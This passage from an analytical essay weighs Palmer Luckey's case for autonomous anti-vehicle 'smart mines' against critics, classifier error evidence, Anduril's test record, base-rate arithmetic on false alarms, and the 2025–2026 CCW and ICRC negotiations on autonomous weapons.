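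Luckey, who accepts that people must remain accountable, could also say that it is much harder to hold anyone accountable for a mine. Someone who steps on a mine twenty years after a war will rarely find out who laid it, whereas a drone can record what its sensors detected and who launched it.

However, a record helps only if somebody acts on it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up their own responsibility. After the shooting in Khowst, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. His story is stronger evidence that people will take responsibility than that their judgment is accurate. Schwarz doubts that legal rules can fully replace personal responsibility. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in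 Ethics & International Affairs, she describes responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to another, and warns that a lawful act may still be unethical.

### A reply to the landmine line: Charles Camosy

Camosy quotes the Pepperdine question in the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026). He objects on the basis of just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, and does not dispute the prediction that AI will make fewer mistakes and so spare civilians. Decisions about who is a noncombatant, and how much harm to civilians a military aim can justify, "absolutely require a human being", he writes. An estimate of how likely someone is to be a civilian would not be a judgment of that kind, however accurate it was.

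He concedes that countries refusing these weapons "may very well lose ground" to Russia, China or armed groups. But he thinks the firebombing of Dresden and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima also served military goals and were still wrong. He cites the diplomacy against landmines as proof that countries can escape an arms race, and he supports an American bill that would require meaningful human control.

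Luckey could reply that the bombers of Dresden and Hiroshima burned civilians, while he wants weapons that spare them. The analogy works only for someone who already accepts that letting a machine choose is a comparable wrong. The mine precedent has also weakened since five of Russia's neighbours and near neighbours left the treaty. Still, unlike most critics, Camosy accepts that his principle could lead to the loss of lives and territory, and he defends it anyway.

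### Replies to Luckey by name: his definitions and his profits

Current Affairs' *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire* does not discuss the landmine comparison, but it quotes a relevant reply. Asked whether a weapons company should stop supplying a customer who targets innocent civilians, Luckey responded with questions, including "What is a civilian? And who decides?" The article accuses him of using borderline cases to deny that clear ones exist. His landmine argument, however, depends on a clear case, a bus full of children.

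Luckey may have been disputing who should set the limits, since he thinks elected governments, not companies, should do it. This charitable reading would make his two positions consistent. But a weapon that spares civilians needs a working definition of a civilian before anyone launches it, and some of the people who turn that definition into software will work for Anduril.

The magazine also objects that Luckey gains financially if people believe the country urgently needs autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the US government combined more than 120 Anduril contracts into one worth up to $20 billion, and the company expects to sell shares to the public. Schwarz made a broader version of this objection in an article that ZNetwork republished, which opens with Luckey's "propagandist" remark. She argues that venture-backed start-ups have to promise a revolution to attract money, and that their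 claims are "usually unverifiable, because they address the future". She also reports Luckey's admission that Anduril initially spent more on lawyers and lobbyists than on engineers.

Luckey's financial stake in Anduril doesn't make his argument false, and Arkin reached a similar conclusion without such a stake. But it does affect how far to trust Luckey on matters that outsiders cannot easily see, such as how often an Anduril weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in smoke, at night or against an enemy who is trying to fool it. It makes sense to ask for independent test results on those matters.

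## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

### Can a weapon tell a bus from a tank?

Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of technology at The New School and speaks for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked CNN Business about Anduril's system, "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" He added that nobody really knows without testing it (Stanford CIS, *Palmer Luckey's second act*). Anduril does not appear to have published such rates, so most of the evidence comes from other systems.

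School buses were a standard example of failed image recognition long before Luckey mentioned them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and a leading image classifier mistook a school bus for an ostrich. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) used the result to argue against autonomous weapons. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer models of familiar objects, and a classifier identified a school bus as a garbage truck, a punching bag or a snowplough, depending on the angle.

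The altered image that a network mistook for an ostrich matters less than it seems, because an enemy cannot edit the pixels inside a mine's camera. Misclassifications of rotated buses are more relevant to war, since a blast can tip a vehicle on its side, though many of the poses in Alcorn's study would never occur on a road.

Vision models are now far better, and the best should rarely misidentify a bus in an ordinary picture. But a mine has to identify every passing vehicle correctly, and its small computer may run a much weaker model.

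The public figures on military systems are older and worse. In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described experimental software for detecting missiles. When the viewing angle changed, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one American corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, which dropped to about 30% in snow. Newer versions have probably improved, but these figures are a reason to doubt Luckey's confidence that a machine would never confuse a fishing boat with a destroyer.

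Armies also try to fool recognition systems. Ukraine built wooden copies of its rocket launchers in 2022, and Russia fired cruise missiles at them. Russian crews have since covered tanks with sheet metal to protect them from drones, and some now look like sheds. These tricks mainly lead the attacker to waste ammunition or miss a tank. Civilians would be endangered if an army learned that the mines spare buses and began moving soldiers by bus.

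A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it becomes civilian again when they get off. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives this example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Better shape recognition would not show whether the bus is a lawful target, because it looks the same with or without the soldiers.

Telling a civilian from a fighter is even harder. A fighter may wear ordinary clothes, and the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Luckey's example of a bus and a tank fairly illustrates what sensors can do for anti-vehicle mines, but success with those mines would be little evidence that a drone could correctly choose human targets in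 a town.

### Anduril's record in tests and in Ukraine

Published reports on Anduril's machines describe crashes, jamming and software faults, but not mistaken targets. Two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, according to Reuters. One fell from 2.4 km, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In January 2025, a Ghost X helicopter drone crashed during an Army exercise in Germany, and Anduril blamed a rotor.

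More than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut themselves down in May 2025 after failing to follow instructions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril had sent about 40 of its earlier Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, according to DroneXL (2025), and they struggled against Russian jamming.

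Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the recent crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the company deliberately pushes prototypes to their limits, The Defense Post reports. That is a reasonable way to develop aircraft, and crashing on a test range is a different failure from hitting a civilian vehicle. The trouble in Ukraine supports Luckey's warning about jamming, but it also shows that his company had not solved the problem.

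Anduril's public figures do not resolve Asaro's objection. According to Mid Bay News, Anduril said the Altius drone family had flown more than 2,000 hours but released no success rates. Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". That total does not show how many drones missed or what they hit instead.

### How a small error rate adds up

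Even a very accurate mine can hit mostly civilians if few tanks use the road. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that *r* civilian vehicles pass for every tank. The mine has one shot, fires at a share *d* of the tanks that pass (its detection rate) and wrongly fires at a share *f* of the civilian vehicles (its false-alarm rate). For each tank on the road there are *rf* chances of a shot at a civilian vehicle and *d* chances of a shot at the tank. The chance that the one shot hits a civilian vehicle is therefore:

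*rf* / (*rf* + *d*)

With 200 civilian vehicles per tank, the results are:

| Mine | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Chance that the shot hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at anything | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fairly good sensor | 1% | 90% | 69% |
| Very good sensor | 0.1% | 90% | 18% |
| Very good sensor that misses most tanks in snow | 0.1% | 30% | 40% |

Luckey can point to the large drop from 99.5% to 18%, but his critics can reply that nearly one in five of the very good mines would still destroy a civilian vehicle. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require a sensor that makes no more than one false alarm for about every 22,000 civilian vehicles.

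The risk to civilians also grows the longer a mine stays active. If the front moves and no more tanks come, a mine with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of hitting at least one of the next 1,000 civilian vehicles to pass, unless a timer switches it off first.

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that errors are independent. A mine that misreads one model of bus may misread it every time, and so may every other mine with the same software. An essay in Common Dreams (2021) makes this point about autonomous weapons in general, arguing that people make mistakes too, but one faulty algorithm can repeat a mistake across a whole arsenal.

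Self-driving cars show that false alarms are a practical problem even for well-funded engineers. Cummings (2026) found that possible false detections were by far the largest category of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. In these crashes, the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it, whereas a mine that made the same mistake would fire.

### Would the proposed bans forbid the smart mine?

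Most of the proposed rules would not ban autonomous weapons outright. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and limiting the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign Asaro speaks for, wants binding law. Its long-standing policy is similar. It would ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the others. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the CCW's expert group, sets out a more cautious version.

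| Issue | Red Cross, 2021 | Stop Killer Robots | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Effect on a mine that fires only at tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban | No specific ban | None, since it targets vehicles |
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | Ban if people cannot meaningfully control them | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Depends on test results |
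| Permitted targets | Objects that are military by nature | Limits on type | Military objects | Allows tanks |
| Time and place | Limits, such as use only where there are no civilians | Limits on both | Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | Could keep it off a road that buses use |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and timely deactivation | Meaningful human control | Deactivation or self-destruction | A timer might satisfy the draft, but not the other two |

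The row on time and place is the most awkward for Luckey's argument. His example is a mine on a road used by school buses, where the Red Cross would prefer no autonomous weapon at all. The Red Cross would let an army use one against tanks where there are no civilians, but the ability to recognise a school bus is much less useful there.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed banning any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words. The proposal would therefore ban a smart anti-personnel mine, however well it recognised children.

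The experts adopted their final text on 4 September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened it. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* report, the two delegations removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review targets picked by AI before an attack. The text still calls for human control and judgement. The smart mine would count as autonomous under it, because the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said that a weapon counts if it picks its own targets within a class, according to a United Nations transcript. This would make the mine subject to the rules but wouldn't make it illegal.

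The Red Cross does not insist on a person at the controls either. Its delegate told the experts that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore objected to wording that seemed to imply constant control, because an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat. Luckey's complaint about radio links is a good reply to anyone who wants a pilot for every weapon, but the main texts do not require one.

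### What governments decided in Geneva

None of these texts is binding, and the CCW's members did not agree to make one binding in November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

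In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last hours of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

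### The alleged "shadow campaign"

Luckey says the adversaries behind the alleged campaign at the UN ask whether everyone can agree "that a robot should never be able to decide who lives and dies", according to Slashdot.

Russia has publicly argued the opposite. In December 2023, in the last General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons before Luckey spoke, Russia voted against a resolution that expressed concern about the weapons and requested a UN report. China and Iran abstained, and the United States voted in favour. By November 2025, the United States was voting with Russia against such a resolution. When the subject came up again on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in favour, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

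In September 2026, a Russian delegate told CCW members that Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and that these weapons could significantly reduce harm. The speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is similar to Luckey's argument.

China fits Luckey's suspicion better. Since 2018 it has said that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in 2022 it defined the unacceptable ones very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started. A government could support that ban to look restrained while it kept building almost any weapon it liked. But such a ban would not disarm the West either, and by Luckey's account it would not affect Anduril, since all its weapons have a kill switch.

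Public votes show that the open pressure for a treaty comes largely from countries that are neutral or friendly to the United States, though votes cannot rule out secret lobbying. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *The Guardian*. Luckey's quoted remarks contain no evidence that a secret lobbying campaign misled these governments, although someone who believes in such a campaign could claim that it did.

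### Does the ability to discriminate protect civilians?

A weapon that can recognise civilians protects them only if the people using it want to spare them. In May 2025 the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro river in Kherson had killed almost 150 civilians since the previous July. The drone operators could see whom they were attacking through the drones' cameras, and they hit people on foot, in cars and in ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

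The drone attacks in Kherson are evidence against assuming that better sensors lead to fewer civilian deaths. They don't show that autonomous weapons misidentify people, because human pilots flew those drones. Luckey could argue that software which refused to attack an ambulance would have saved lives there, and it would have. But the army that buys a weapon decides what it may attack, and an army that hunts civilians has no reason to install such software.

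The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, involved a different kind of failure. According to press reports, outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Palantir, whose Maven software helped select targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault.

If the reports about old intelligence are right, a more accurate missile would not have helped, because someone had already put the wrong building on the target list. In 1999, American bombs also hit the wrong building, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military office. In Iraq in 2003, the United States made 50 precision strikes on individual leaders. Human Rights Watch found that none killed its intended target, though they killed dozens of civilians, partly because the satellite-phone positions used to aim them were only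 accurate to about 100 metres.

There is still good evidence that precision can reduce civilian harm. NATO dropped about 23,600 munitions on Yugoslavia in 78 days in 1999, and investigators for the UN war crimes tribunal put civilian deaths at around 500. The firebombing of Tokyo killed more than 80,000 people in one night in 1945. Guided weapons explain only part of the difference, because the bombers of Tokyo meant to burn a city and NATO did not, and most of NATO's munitions were unguided. But guidance let NATO's pilots hit a single building in a city without flattening the surrounding streets, which the crews of 1945 could not have done.

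Two of NATO's worst mistakes in that war also support Luckey's argument. On 14 April its pilots, flying high to avoid air defences, mistook a convoy near Djakovica for military vehicles and attacked it. The convoy included tractors pulling refugees, and about 70 people died. On 1 May a missile aimed at a bridge at Lužane killed about 40 people when it hit a bus that had driven onto the bridge after the pilot fired. Software that recognised tractors might have prevented the first attack, and a missile that could recognise a bus and steer away might have prevented the second, though in both cases a pilot could still have chosen the target.
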